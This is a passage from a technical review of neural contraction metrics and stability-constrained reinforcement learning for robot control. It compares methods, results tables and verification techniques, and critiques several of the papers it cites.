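The training set contains 130,000 triples of a state, a reference state and a reference action, drawn independently and uniformly from chosen ranges. The inequality involves only one instant, so training doesn't require simulating trajectories. It does require a model that gives f, B and their derivatives. The model need not be polynomial, and in one test it included a neural network fitted to measurements of the airflow under a drone close to the ground.

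Some models have no suitable metric. In the simplest model of a car, the inputs are speed and turning rate, and the car does not move without an input, so f = 0. A sideways displacement then does not shrink on its own, and the condition on unreachable directions cannot hold. Training with the main loss alone also gave a poor controller. A four-state model worked. Its speed is a state variable between 1 and 2, so the car is always moving and can correct a sideways error by changing its heading.

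#### The tracking results

Sun and colleagues tested the controllers on randomly generated references and starting errors. They divided the tracking error by its initial size and summed it over each run. The table gives the total that 95% of runs stayed below, so lower is better.

| System | Joint training | Sums of squares | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone, 6 states | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
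| Quadrotor, 9 states | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| Drone near the ground, 6 states | 0.588 | not applicable | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway, 4 states | 0.704 | not applicable | failed | 1.408 |

The sum-of-squares method needs polynomial dynamics and a particular structure in B, which excludes the last two systems. It also has to compute geodesics, which raised its total time per step to 3.4 milliseconds for the planar drone and 12.6 milliseconds for the quadrotor, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds for the trained controller. Predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions at every step, took 2 to 3.5 seconds in the implementation tested.

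The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair than the table suggests, because joint training used derivatives of the model's equations while the reinforcement learning baseline learned only from simulated runs. On five further systems, the two methods were nearly equal for a pendulum and a two-link arm, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on the car (0.275 against 0.290). Joint training did clearly better on a ten-state quadrotor (1.239 against 2.081). The reference trajectories for the Segway and a cart-pole had zero action and started at rest in balance, so those tests measured recovery to one point, not the ability to follow arbitrary paths.

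These results showed that the approach could work for systems that polynomial methods cannot handle, but they did not prove contraction over the ranges used in training. Sun and colleagues proved contraction only for the car, with a simpler controller, a rate of 0.1 instead of 1, and deviations of at most 0.1 in each variable. The main change since then is that Harapanahalli and colleagues included certified bounds on the inequality in the training loss.

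Other recent work applies this design to larger systems and to systems with rotations. *Contraction-based Neural Control for Cooperative Aerial Payload Transportation with Variable-length Cables* (2026) uses the same controller form with 24 error components and nine inputs. *Neural Robust Control on Lie Groups Using Contraction Methods (Extended Version)* (2026) replaces the difference x − x* with an error suited to rotations, which cannot be subtracted like ordinary vectors. Training still uses samples, and the paper acknowledges that learning errors may remain.

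### Imitating metrics from convex optimisation

To build a neural contraction metric, Tsukamoto and Chung first solve a convex optimisation problem for the metric at many sampled states, then train a network to reproduce the solutions. The optimisation minimises an upper bound on the long-run tracking error, so it trades off the contraction rate against the bounds on the metric instead of maximising the rate alone.

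The controller multiplies the deviation x − x* by a gain computed from the metric, much as a linear quadratic regulator does. This works for a finite deviation because the method writes the dynamics as a state-dependent matrix times the state. For example, −x³ becomes (−x²) × x. The controller doesn't need to compute a geodesic, and while the robot is running, the network replaces the optimisation.

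The training targets come from a solver that either satisfies the constraints at a state or reports that it cannot, so a failure is easier to locate than in joint training. However, the targets take work to produce. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, point out that imitation needs a dense data set, that each metric takes time to compute, and that the data required grows with the number of states.

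An error in the fitted metric M changes the gain, which produces an action error proportional to the deviation. Such an error lowers the contraction rate, with ε₁ equal to the error in the gain. A network that fits the metric well on average can therefore still lose the guarantee at states where the gain error is too large.

### Training for a small tube

*Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* trains directly for a small gain α from a disturbance w to the outputs z that the designer cares about, such as position. If the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories start together, the largest deviation in z is at most α times the largest disturbance.

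The proof uses two inequalities. Let V be the squared metric length of a displacement between two trajectories, and let δw and δz be the corresponding differences in disturbance and output. The first inequality is

dV/dt ≤ −2cV + μ|δw|²,

where μ is a positive number that training also adjusts. For trajectories that start together, 2cV therefore never exceeds μ times the largest value of |δw|². The second inequality is

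|δz|² ≤ α(2cV + (α − μ)|δw|²).

Substituting the limit on 2cV cancels μ and leaves |δz| ≤ α times the largest |δw|.

The loss penalises violations of both inequalities and includes terms for the two metric conditions from Sun and colleagues and for α itself. After training, the designer can freeze the networks and minimise α again for a different output. Choosing the action as the output gives a bound on the control effort the disturbance can cause, and the planner can subtract this bound from the actuator limits.

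The tests used 130,000 training samples and disturbances of size up to 1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the position error over 100 runs. In each run, both trajectories started in the same state.

| System | Joint training | Robust joint training | Robust metric from sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 0.074 ± 0.047 | 0.064 ± 0.042 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Quadrotor | 0.051 ± 0.026 | 0.032 ± 0.015 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
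| Drone near the ground | 0.008 ± 0.003 | 0.007 ± 0.002 | not applicable |
| Two-link arm | 0.034 ± 0.017 | 0.030 ± 0.013 | not applicable |

Only the quadrotor shows a large improvement over ordinary joint training, with 37% lower error. The guaranteed bound improved more than the error did. In a planning task with obstacles, the planner found a path for the planar drone with the robust tube, but no feasible path with the tube from ordinary joint training. Part of this advantage comes from bounding position alone, whereas the ordinary method bounds the deviation of all states together. Running the trained controller also took about 50 times less computation than running the sum-of-squares version, which needs geodesics.

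However, both trained methods violated their matrix inequalities at a similar share of points. If the inequalities fail at some states, the tube calculated from them is only an estimate, even if every simulated run stays inside it.

### Choices and signs of trouble

#### A high rate with poor metric bounds

Results are most sensitive to the required contraction rate. In the tests of robust metrics, useful decay rates for the squared distance were between 0.5 and 2, equivalent to contraction rates of 0.25 to 1. Smaller values gave slow convergence, and with larger ones training failed to find a stabilising controller. *ContractionPPO* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train walking robots, reports the same difficulty with high rates.

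Even when training succeeds, a higher rate may not reduce the deviation bound. In the two-state system, a stronger off-diagonal entry in W raises the limit on the rate from 3 to 9 and then to 41, but it also raises the smallest possible √(b/a) from 1.6 to 4.2 to 20. The deviation bound at these limits is 0.54ε, 0.47ε and 0.49ε, so the increase in √(b/a) offsets almost all of the benefit of the higher rate. With the settings Sun and colleagues used for most systems, a rate of 0.5 and √(b/a) of up to 10, the guaranteed deviation can be as much as 20 times the disturbance.

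Every term in the contraction inequality is proportional to the metric M, so dividing M by 100 makes every violation 100 times smaller without improving the controller. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of contraction unless the bounds on M are also known. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) penalises large entries and eigenvalues near zero, partly to prevent the optimiser from reducing the loss just by rescaling M.

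#### Large inputs

Raising the rate within a fixed metric has a different drawback. The next table uses the two-state system with the W that allows any rate below 3. For each rate, it uses the smallest ρ that works. The last column gives the deviation caused by a sensor error of size d, which the feedback gain turns into an action error.

| Rate c | Size of the gain K | Bound for action error ε | Bound for sensor error d |
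|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.7ε | 8.1d |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.87ε | 5.2d |
| 2.9 | 10 | 0.60ε | 6.2d |
| 2.99 | 44 | 0.58ε | 25d |

Going from 2.9 to 2.99 more than quadruples the gain but reduces the action-error bound by only 3%. It also makes the loop four times as sensitive to sensor errors, and the actuators reach their limits at much smaller deviations. None of the conditions above includes those limits. The tanh in Sun and colleagues' controller does not keep actions within them, because training can make K₂ arbitrarily large, so the engineer still has to check the largest action against the motors' limits.

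#### Violations between samples

For the planar drone, 130,000 samples cover the space sparsely because each sample has 14 coordinates: six for the state, six for the reference state and two for the reference action. A regular grid of 130,000 points would have barely more than two values per coordinate. The inequality can hold at every sample and still fail between them, particularly if the networks have steep slopes. Testing on fresh samples, or searching for the worst state by gradient ascent, can expose failures but cannot show that there are none.

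Good tracking does not prove that the inequality holds everywhere either. Sun and colleagues saw all their simulated trajectories converge even when the inequality failed at some points. This can happen because contraction is sufficient but not necessary for convergence, so a brief expansion may do no harm. They therefore offer an alternative, statistical guarantee. If a new reference and starting error come from the same distribution as the test runs, the total error should exceed the 95% level at most 5% of the time. The guarantee does not cover references chosen differently.

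#### Errors in a learned model

If the model comes from data, the certificate applies to the model and not directly to the machine. If the model's velocity is wrong by at most η, the deviation bound implies that the machine stays within √(b/a) η/c of the model's trajectory, or 20η with the settings above. As with action errors, the bound η has to hold throughout the tube.

Certifying that the real loop contracts is harder, because contraction depends on derivatives. With a constant metric, an error of size J in the closed loop's Jacobian can reduce the rate by up to √(b/a) J. At a rate of 0.5 and √(b/a) = 10, an error of 0.05 is enough to remove the guarantee. An accurate model can have larger derivative errors than this, as can an accurate learned policy.

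Cho and colleagues add that enforcing the inequality one state at a time may make a policy more sensitive to bias in a learned model, because the loss doesn't measure how errors add up along a trajectory. They therefore train the policy on a reward accumulated over whole trajectories.

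## Reinforcement learning with a stability condition

The reward in reinforcement learning rarely measures whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other. An engineer can add a stability condition to the structure of the policy, to the reward, to the training loss, or between the policy and the actuators. Training is never perfect, so a condition in the reward or the loss holds only as far as training succeeded, whereas one built into the structure holds even when the policy is badly trained.

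| Approach | Where the condition enters | Guarantee for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable parametrisation | Structure of the policy | Stability for every weight setting, given an accurate model and a stabilising base controller |
| Lyapunov reward | Reward | ISS near the target, if the policy is close enough to the exact optimum |
| Contraction-metric reward | Reward | None, because the convergence proof covers only the exact optimum |
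| Contraction penalty | Training loss | None, because training only samples the inequality |
| Filter with a learned metric | Action, after the policy has chosen it | None, because the metric is approximate |

### Policies that are stable for every weight setting

Training changes a network's weights thousands of times, and any update could destabilise the loop. One remedy is to write the policy so that every weight setting is stable. Suppose a policy has one memory variable s, with s(t+1) = ks(t) + y(t) for an input y. The memory fades only if k lies between −1 and 1. Setting k = tanh(θ) and training θ ensures this, because tanh always lies in that range.

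Recurrent equilibrium networks, developed by Revay, Wang and Manchester, extend the idea to many memory variables. Leaving out constant offsets, the network is

s(t+1) = As(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂y(t)

w(t) = σ(Cs(t) + Dw(t) + Ey(t)),

and its output is a linear combination of s, w and y. The activation function σ, such as tanh, has a slope between 0 and 1. Since w appears on both sides, the network has to solve an equation for it at each step, hence the word "equilibrium".

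To see when such a network contracts, take two copies with the same inputs. Let Δs and Δw be the differences between them, and Δv the difference in the argument of σ. The limits on the slope imply that Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit i. The network contracts in a constant metric P if, for some positive weights hᵢ and some ρ below 1,

|Δs(t+1)|²_P − ρ²|Δs(t)|²_P + 2 Σ hᵢΔwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0

whenever Δs and Δw are not both zero. The sum is never negative, so the squared metric length has to shrink. The expression is quadratic in Δs and Δw, so one matrix inequality covers every state. After a change of variables, the inequality says that a certain matrix H is positive definite. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix X and sets H to XᵀX plus a small multiple of the identity, which is always positive definite. The blocks of H then determine A, B₁, C and D.

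A contracting policy can still destabilise the system it controls. The policy u = 0.5x has no memory, so it contracts trivially, but in the system x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) it makes the state grow by 60% per step.

#### The Youla parametrisation

The Youla parametrisation, an established tool of linear control, solves this by changing what the network receives. The engineer supplies a stabilising base policy and a model of the system. At each step the model predicts the next state, and the network Q receives only the prediction error. With the base policy −0.2x, the action is

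u(t) = −0.2x(t) + Q(prediction errors up to step t).

If the model is exact, it accounts for Q's output, so the prediction error at step t is the previous action error e(t−1). Q's output therefore does not affect its input. If Q amplifies its input by at most a factor g, and action errors are at most ε, the total disturbance to the loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + Q + e(t) is at most (1 + g)ε, and the deviation is at most 10(1 + g)ε.

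Within this family, training can do much better than the base policy. If Q outputs −0.9 times the latest prediction error, each action cancels what is left of the previous error, and the deviation falls from 10ε to ε. But training can also do worse while keeping the loop stable, since the bound rises to 100ε with g = 9. Keeping deviations small therefore also requires limiting g, which recurrent equilibrium networks can do through a similar matrix inequality.

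The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the state grows by 15% per step but the model assumes 10%, the prediction error contains an extra 0.05x(t−1). Q's output then feeds back into its input, and the proof works only if g is below 1. This limit is exact here, because if Q passes the prediction error through unchanged, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + 0.05x(t−1) plus error terms, and a constant deviation never fades.

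Barbara, Wang and Manchester apply the parametrisation to nonlinear systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. An observer estimates the rest, and the base controller and observer must make the loop contract before learning starts. This requirement is demanding because the engineer must first solve the problem described in the previous section.

For a linear system with an exact model, suitable choices of Q can produce every stabilising controller, so in principle the restriction does not lower the achievable reward. A network of limited size, however, can represent only some of these controllers. On nonlinear tasks, the restriction lowers the achievable reward when the best behaviour does not contract, for example when a robot should choose between two docks.

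Cho and colleagues describe another design that builds stability into the weights. It changes coordinates so that the contraction constraints become linear, then restricts the signs of the policy's weights. The required coordinates may not exist, particularly for systems with many states.

### Rewards built from a Lyapunov function

If no stabilising structure is available, the engineer can reward stable behaviour and hope that training finds it. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) proves what the best policy for such a reward would achieve.

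The method starts from a control Lyapunov function V, which lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|². In every state x, some available action must reduce V to at most qV(x) in one step, where q < 1. The cost per step is V(x), plus a penalty if V(x⁺) exceeds qV(x), where x⁺ is the next state. Future costs are discounted by a factor γ < 1. Unlike a hard constraint, the penalty lets the policy violate the decrease condition for a step if doing so lowers the total discounted cost.

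Let J(x) be the lowest possible total cost from x. The proof takes three steps:

1. A controller that always reduces V to qV pays no penalty, so its total cost is at most V(x)(1 + γq + γ²q² + …) = V(x)/(1 − γq). The optimal cost J(x) cannot be higher.
2. The cost of the current step is at least V(x), and so at least (1 − γq)J(x).
3. J(x) equals the cost of the current step plus γJ(x⁺). Subtracting the current cost leaves γJ(x⁺) ≤ γqJ(x), so J(x⁺) ≤ qJ(x).

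J is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal policy, and the state satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ √(c₂/(c₁(1 − γq))) × q^(t/2) × |x(0)|.

For the one-variable system with V = x², the policy −0.2x gives q = 0.81. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.25 × 0.9^t × |x(0)|. This bound is conservative, because the optimal policy brings the state to zero in one step if the actuator is strong enough.

The proof does not depend on the penalty. All three steps still hold when the penalty's weight is zero, so the theorem does not explain why penalising a slow decrease should help in practice.

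#### The reward used in practice

For actual training, Olkin and colleagues use the reward exp(−V/σ²), with a clipped penalty and a separate penalty on large actions. Far from the target this reward is almost flat, so the policy has little incentive to return, and the theorem covers only a region around the target. Without the action penalty, the argument works for V up to about 3σ² in the example above, or about σ² with γ = 0.9. The action penalty shrinks the region further. It must also be at most a constant multiple of V under the known stabilising controller, so it cannot penalise actions needed at the target.

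#### From the optimal policy to a learned one

The ISS result covers both a bounded push on the state and a learned policy that differs from the optimal one by a bounded amount. The second disturbance is an action error in the sense used throughout this report, measured against the optimal policy. Either disturbance can raise J by up to some amount s at each step, so J settles below s/(1 − q) and |x| below √(s/(c₁(1 − q))).

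The proof assumes only that J is continuous, so it leaves open how s depends on the action error ε. If J changes at most in proportion to the change in the state, s is proportional to ε and the bound on |x| is proportional to √ε, so reducing the error a hundredfold shrinks the bound only tenfold. A deviation proportional to ε requires a smoother J. The result also concerns distance from one resting point, not distance between trajectories, and it applies only while the state stays inside the region despite the disturbances.

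The hardest assumption to check is that the learned policy is close to the optimal one throughout the region. Olkin and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. PPO does not measure how far the policy is from the optimal one, and a high average reward does not bound that distance. In a test on a double integrator, a point mass whose input is its acceleration, the trained policy stayed within the theoretical bound from 2,000 sampled starting states.

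They also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which went from standing still to a steady walk. The theory does not cover this case because foot impacts interrupt the smooth dynamics and the target is a repeating motion rather than a point. They note that training uses random actions while the deployed robot uses their mean. They do not compare returns with and without the Lyapunov terms, so how much these terms reduce returns is unknown.

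### Rewards built from a contraction metric

A Lyapunov function for one point does not cover a robot that must follow changing references. Cho and colleagues replace it with a control contraction metric. Their method, contraction-aware reinforcement learning (CARL), gives the reward

1/(1 + (x − x*)ᵀM(x)(x − x*)),

which is 1 on the reference x* and falls towards 0 with distance. A network supplies M. It trains on nearly the same loss as in Sun and colleagues' joint training, using a dynamics model fitted to data. CARL then holds the metric fixed for several policy updates, so that the policy has time to adapt before the reward changes again.

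#### What the proofs cover

Cho and colleagues assume that the system contracts in the metric under at least one policy, and prove that the exact optimal policy then converges to the reference for any discount factor below 1. For exponential convergence, they require a discount factor below exp(2c′h) − 1, where h is the time between updates and c′ is slightly less than the contraction rate. With a contraction rate of 0.5 and ten updates per second, the discount factor must be below about 0.105, whereas their experiments used 0.99.

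The gap is less serious than it looks. The theorem requires the error to shrink at every step, but if the error may rise first, the three-step argument above gives exponential convergence for every discount factor below 1, with q = exp(−2c′h). For small errors and a discount factor of 0.99, the metric distance could temporarily reach about 3.1 times its initial value.

A further theorem is meant to cover errors in the dynamics model. It uses calibration runs to bound the model error with a chosen probability, then derives a bound on the long-run average tracking error. As printed, this average is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the number of steps. Because it divides by the number of steps instead of its square root, the average goes to zero for any bounded error, so the bound holds even for a policy that tracks badly. The same bound on the root-mean-square error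 would be informative, but the printed theorem does not give one.

None of this certifies the policy that PPO returns. The proofs need the exact optimum and a valid metric, and the experiments verify neither.

#### Simulated and real robots

The next table gives accumulated tracking error relative to the initial error; lower is better. Ordinary PPO uses the same reward with M = I, so it is the right baseline for judging the metric. "Narrow data" means that the dynamics model was fitted to 10,000 samples near reference trajectories instead of 100,000 spread over the whole state space.

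| System | CARL | CARL, narrow data | Ordinary PPO | Joint training | Joint training, narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.07 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.06 | 10.8 |
| Planar drone | 7.49 | 7.87 | 12.7 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Drone near the ground | 2.47 | 2.53 | 2.64 | 2.63 | 3.88 |
| Quadrotor | 5.55 | 5.75 | 5.84 | 6.97 | 5.96 |

The metric clearly helps on the planar drone, where the error is 41% below ordinary PPO's, and on the car if the model is good. On the other two systems, the confidence intervals overlap. The metric shows no sign of worsening tracking performance.

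CARL's large advantage over joint training with narrow data is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from access to the simulator. CARL trains its policy in the true simulator and uses the fitted model only for the metric, while joint training derives the whole policy from the fitted model.

Cho and colleagues also ran tests on a wheeled TurtleBot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot with 18 joints, each from five starts along one test trajectory. CARL tracked the trajectory best on all three. Joint training failed completely on the TurtleBot and diverged in several runs on the six-legged robot. CARL took 18% longer to train than PPO on the six-legged robot.

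The TurtleBot and the six-legged robot are modeled as moving only when given an input, so the metric cannot satisfy its training condition, as with Sun and colleagues' simplest car model. This may explain why joint training did so badly. CARL's success on these robots shows that a learned metric can provide a useful reward even when it cannot serve as a certificate.

### A contraction penalty in the training loss

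*ContractionPPO* does not change the task reward but adds a penalty to the loss. The policy sends target joint positions to a PD controller on a four-legged robot. A separate network computes a metric M from the full simulated state, including the body's position and velocity, which the policy does not observe. The real robot runs the policy without this network.

Let e be the difference between the robot's state and its desired state, and V = eᵀMe. The penalty is the positive part of

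(dV/dt + αV)/V + margin,

where α is the required decay rate of the squared distance. Dividing by V is a sensible precaution, because the optimiser can no longer reduce the penalty by shrinking M. However, the penalty tests one displacement at each visited state, and the contraction inequality must hold for all of them. The printed loss also makes the penalty a function of the metric network's weights alone, which leaves unclear how it changes the policy when the two networks share no layers.

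#### A sign error in the certificate

*ContractionPPO* describes the result as certified because of a theorem that would extend the inequality from samples to a whole region. Under this theorem, the loop contracts if the bounds on the dynamics, the slope of the policy and the variation of the metric add up to less than α.

This cannot be right, because requiring faster contraction would make the condition easier to meet. The error is in the sign of α. The matrix that should have no positive eigenvalue contains +α, but the bound on its largest eigenvalue contains −α. For dx/dt = x with M = 1, the sum is 2, so the theorem would certify α = 3. But the left-hand side of the contraction inequality is then 2 + 3 = 5, and trajectories move apart.

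With the sign corrected, the bound is a sum of nonnegative terms plus α, so it can never certify contraction. Larger feedback makes the bound worse even when that feedback is stabilising. The theorem also assumes a forward invariant region and smooth dynamics, and foot contacts violate the smoothness assumption. Without the guarantee, the method is only a penalty on sampled states, so the evidence for the controller has to come from its tests.

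#### Handstands on a moving platform

In the main test, the robot had to hold a handstand on a moving platform without leaving a circle of radius 0.8 metres. The table gives the share of 2,500 episodes that failed.

| Method | Failures |
|---|---|
| *ContractionPPO* | 0% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 20% |
| Ordinary PPO | 99% |
| TumblerNet | 100% |
| Contraction penalty with M = I | 100% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation estimates changes in terrain and load from the robot's recent motion, and TumblerNet is another learned controller. The accompanying text gives different average failure rates of 10% for *ContractionPPO*, 38% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and 89% for PPO. The ranking is the same, but the difference between 0% and 10% matters for a safety claim. If no episode failed, the true failure rate on similar platform motions is probably below about 0.12%.

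The last row is weaker evidence for the learned metric than it seems, because no policy can satisfy the condition with M = I. When two states differ only in position, their velocities are equal, so the ordinary distance between them is not shrinking at that instant. The row therefore shows the effect of training with a penalty that no policy can avoid.

On the real robot, the researchers added wind at 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 metres per second, which was absent from the policy's training. The robot came back after the wind pushed it away from its position, and it stayed inside the circle at every speed. The researchers report no wind tests for the other methods. They also do not report returns, so the failure rates are the only evidence of whether the penalty worsens performance, and the penalty did not increase failures on this task.

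### Filtering the action

A filter checks each action just before the actuator receives it and leaves the reward and loss unchanged. If the action would violate the contraction inequality, the filter changes it by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality. For example, suppose dx/dt = x + u, with a reference at 0, M = 1 and a required rate of 0.5. The squared distance to the reference changes at the rate 2x(x + u), which must be at most −x². At x = 1, the action must therefore be −1.5 or lower, so the filter lowers a policy output of −1.2 to −1.5 and leaves an output of −2 unchanged.

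With an exact model, a valid metric and a strong enough actuator, this would guarantee convergence even during training, when the policy is still bad. It would reduce reward only when the filter intervenes.

*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* tests reinforcement learning with a stability condition on a hydraulic cylinder pushing against a spring. Training on the real machine avoids simulator errors, but hydraulic forces are large enough to damage the rig. The policy adjusts the two gains of an existing force controller instead of setting the valve current directly. K_p multiplies the present error, and K_i multiplies the accumulated error.

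The metric here is closer to a classifier than to a certificate. The researchers trained a network on simulated trajectories so that the contraction expression was negative under stable controllers and positive under unstable ones. The filter also applies the inequality only to the force error, one of eight state variables, so it can miss growth in other directions. In the two-state loop from earlier sections, for example, a filter applied only to x₁ would miss the growth that a difference in x₂ causes.

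#### Tests on the hydraulic rig

The researchers first tested the filter with random gains (K_p between −40 and 40, K_i between −5 and 5). The system became unstable without the filter but stayed stable with it. The average correction was only 0.3% of the maximum output. The filter made no correction when the gains were known to be stable.

The inequality did not always hold, though. The results table lists the share of steps on which the certificate "was verified" as 0.14% for the stable controller and 74.75% for the unstable one. These figures make sense only as violations, since the stable controller's average value was safely negative. If so, the filter cut violations under unstable gains from 74.75% of steps to 37.5%.

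The filter failed when K_p exceeded 100. The researchers suspect sensor noise, which was rare in the metric's training, or the filter's update rate of 100 times per second. They then restricted the policy to K_p between 15 and 90 and K_i between 5 and 15. Under the ideal model any positive gains are stable, so this restriction probably did much to keep training safe. They report that the filter reduced oscillations during training but give no figures.

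The table gives the force-tracking error in newtons for a sine wave with an amplitude of 300 newtons.

| Frequency | Trained on hardware | Trained in simulation | Fixed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 Hz | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 Hz | 8.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 Hz | 11.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Hardware training reduced the error by about 13% at 2 Hz, but at 0.5 Hz the error remained well above that of fixed gains. No runs compare the reward with and without the filter.

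### Adversarial training against action errors

A policy can also be trained against action errors directly, without a stability condition. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets an imaginary adversary add up to ε to each component of every action. A second value network learns to estimate the return if the adversary always makes the worst choice. The policy is then trained to improve a weighted average of its ordinary return and this worst-case return.

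They applied the method to PPO and to TD3, an algorithm for policies without random actions. The table shows results for TD3 on simulated walking robots. Each cell gives the return without perturbations, then the return under the strongest attack they tried.

| Task | Ordinary TD3 | With worst-case value network | Trained alongside an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 705 / 56 |
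| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 2,616 / 1,070 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 3,618 / 914 | 2,865 / 806 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 12,088 / 3,228 | 1,461 / 676 |

The worst-case value network raised returns both with and without attacks. By contrast, training alongside an actual adversary, the older approach in the last column, lost 85% of the ordinary return on HalfCheetah. But even with the worst-case value network, policies lost between 54% and 75% of their return under the strongest attack, and on HalfCheetah their gain over ordinary TD3 under that attack was smaller than the standard errors.

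Nie and colleagues prove that their value update is a "contraction mapping", which means that repeated updates bring any two estimates of the return closer together. This property implies nothing about whether two trajectories of the robot move closer together. The proof also assumes that each update finds the worst perturbation exactly, but the experiments search for it by gradient descent, which may miss it.

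A good worst-case return does not bound the deviation either. If the reward measures forward speed, a policy can drift sideways without losing any reward. Even with a reward of −|x|, the discounted return can be good while the deviation grows over time, as with the value functions discussed earlier.

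## Proving the contraction inequality over a whole region

Training and testing check the contraction inequality at finitely many states, but a certificate has to hold at every state in a region. Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of MA + AᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM at the state x, so that the inequality holds wherever h(x) ≤ 0. Suppose there is one state variable and h(x) = −0.1 + 0.3 sin²(50πx). At x = 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, h is −0.1, so a training loss on these samples is zero. Halfway between them, h is +0.2 and the inequality fails.

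### A grid with a safety margin

We can prove the inequality from samples if we also know how fast h can change. Suppose h changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within τ of a sample. Then h at any state exceeds its value at the nearest sample by at most Λτ. If h ≤ −Λτ at every sample, the inequality holds throughout the region. In the example, the slope of h reaches 47 and τ is 0.01, so h would have to be −0.47 or lower at every sample. The sampled values are only −0.1, so they fail the test.

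The number of samples depends on the slack s, the amount by which the inequality holds at the worst state. On the box where every state variable lies between −1 and 1, a grid with N points per axis has spacing 2/(N − 1). The states farthest from the grid points are the cell centres, so τ = √n/(N − 1) for n state variables. The test passes if Λτ ≤ s, so N = 1 + √n Λ/s points per axis are enough. The table uses Λ = 10 and s = 0.1.

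| State variables | Points per axis | Points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 20,449 |
| 4 | 201 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 246 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 318 | 10²⁵ |

At a billion checks per second, the last grid would take about 300 million years.

Λ also needs a proof, because the steepest change seen between samples may not be the steepest in the region. For polynomial dynamics and metrics, Preciado divides the region into smaller boxes to tighten the bound, computes the coefficients of each matrix entry exactly, and bounds the entry's slope by adding up their absolute values. A loose Λ requires a finer grid. On one two-state system, metrics from a network with six neurons had a median Λ of 413, compared with 8.6 for metrics built from linear functions of the state. The neural metrics needed 8,001 points per axis instead of 2,001, and only one of the 13 that passed on the fine grid also passed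 on the coarser one.

### Bounding a whole box of states at once

Bound propagation avoids the grid by bounding h over an entire box of states. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the calculation with an interval that contains it. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An increasing activation function maps the ends of this interval to the ends of the next one, so the calculation can continue through a network layer by layer.

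The contraction inequality also involves the policy's slope, which *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) bounds with the same intervals. A network's Jacobian is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activation functions, and the interval for each neuron's input limits the slope of that neuron's activation function.

Interval arithmetic loses precision when a variable appears more than once. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −1 to 1, because it treats the two occurrences as unrelated. Linear bound propagation keeps track of the relation by using linear functions of the input as bounds, instead of plain numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used verifier does this.

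Suppose we want to bound ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and −x between −1 and 1, so it bounds their sum between −1 and 2. The linear method instead bounds ReLU(x) between the lines x and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting x leaves bounds of 0 and (1 − x)/2. The upper bound is at most 1, so this method gives a range of 0 to 1, which is exact.

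#### Two forms of the same inequality

Rewriting the inequality can also reduce the loss of precision. Harapanahalli and colleagues illustrate this with one state variable. Let M = θ², let A be the slope of the closed loop, and let θ̇ be the rate at which θ changes along the trajectory. The left-hand side of the contraction inequality is

θ²A + Aθ² + θθ̇ + θ̇θ + 2cθ²,

which equals 2θ(θ̇ + θ(A + c)). Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 1, θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and A between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the first form gives [−5.75, 1.5], which does not rule out a violation. On the second form it gives [−5, 0], which proves the inequality.

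The first form gives a looser bound because interval arithmetic can use θ = 1 in the terms that raise the total and θ = 0.5 in the terms that lower it. The second form adds θ̇ and θ(A + c) before multiplying by θ, so the same θ multiplies both. Its result happens to be exact in this example.

For several states, they write M = ΘᵀΘ + aI and define

G = Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(A + cI)) + a(A + cI).

The left-hand side of the contraction inequality is G + Gᵀ, so the inequality holds exactly when μ(G), the logarithmic norm for ordinary distance, is at most zero. Using G requires only a transpose. The change of coordinates ΘAΘ⁻¹ from the earlier test would give an equivalent condition, but it would require bounds on a matrix inverse, which are hard to calculate.

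### From bounds on entries to a bound on the matrix

Bound propagation gives an interval for each entry of G. The logarithmic norm is convex, so its largest value over these intervals occurs at a corner, where every entry is at one end of its interval. A system with ten states has 100 entries and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ corners, more than 10³⁰.

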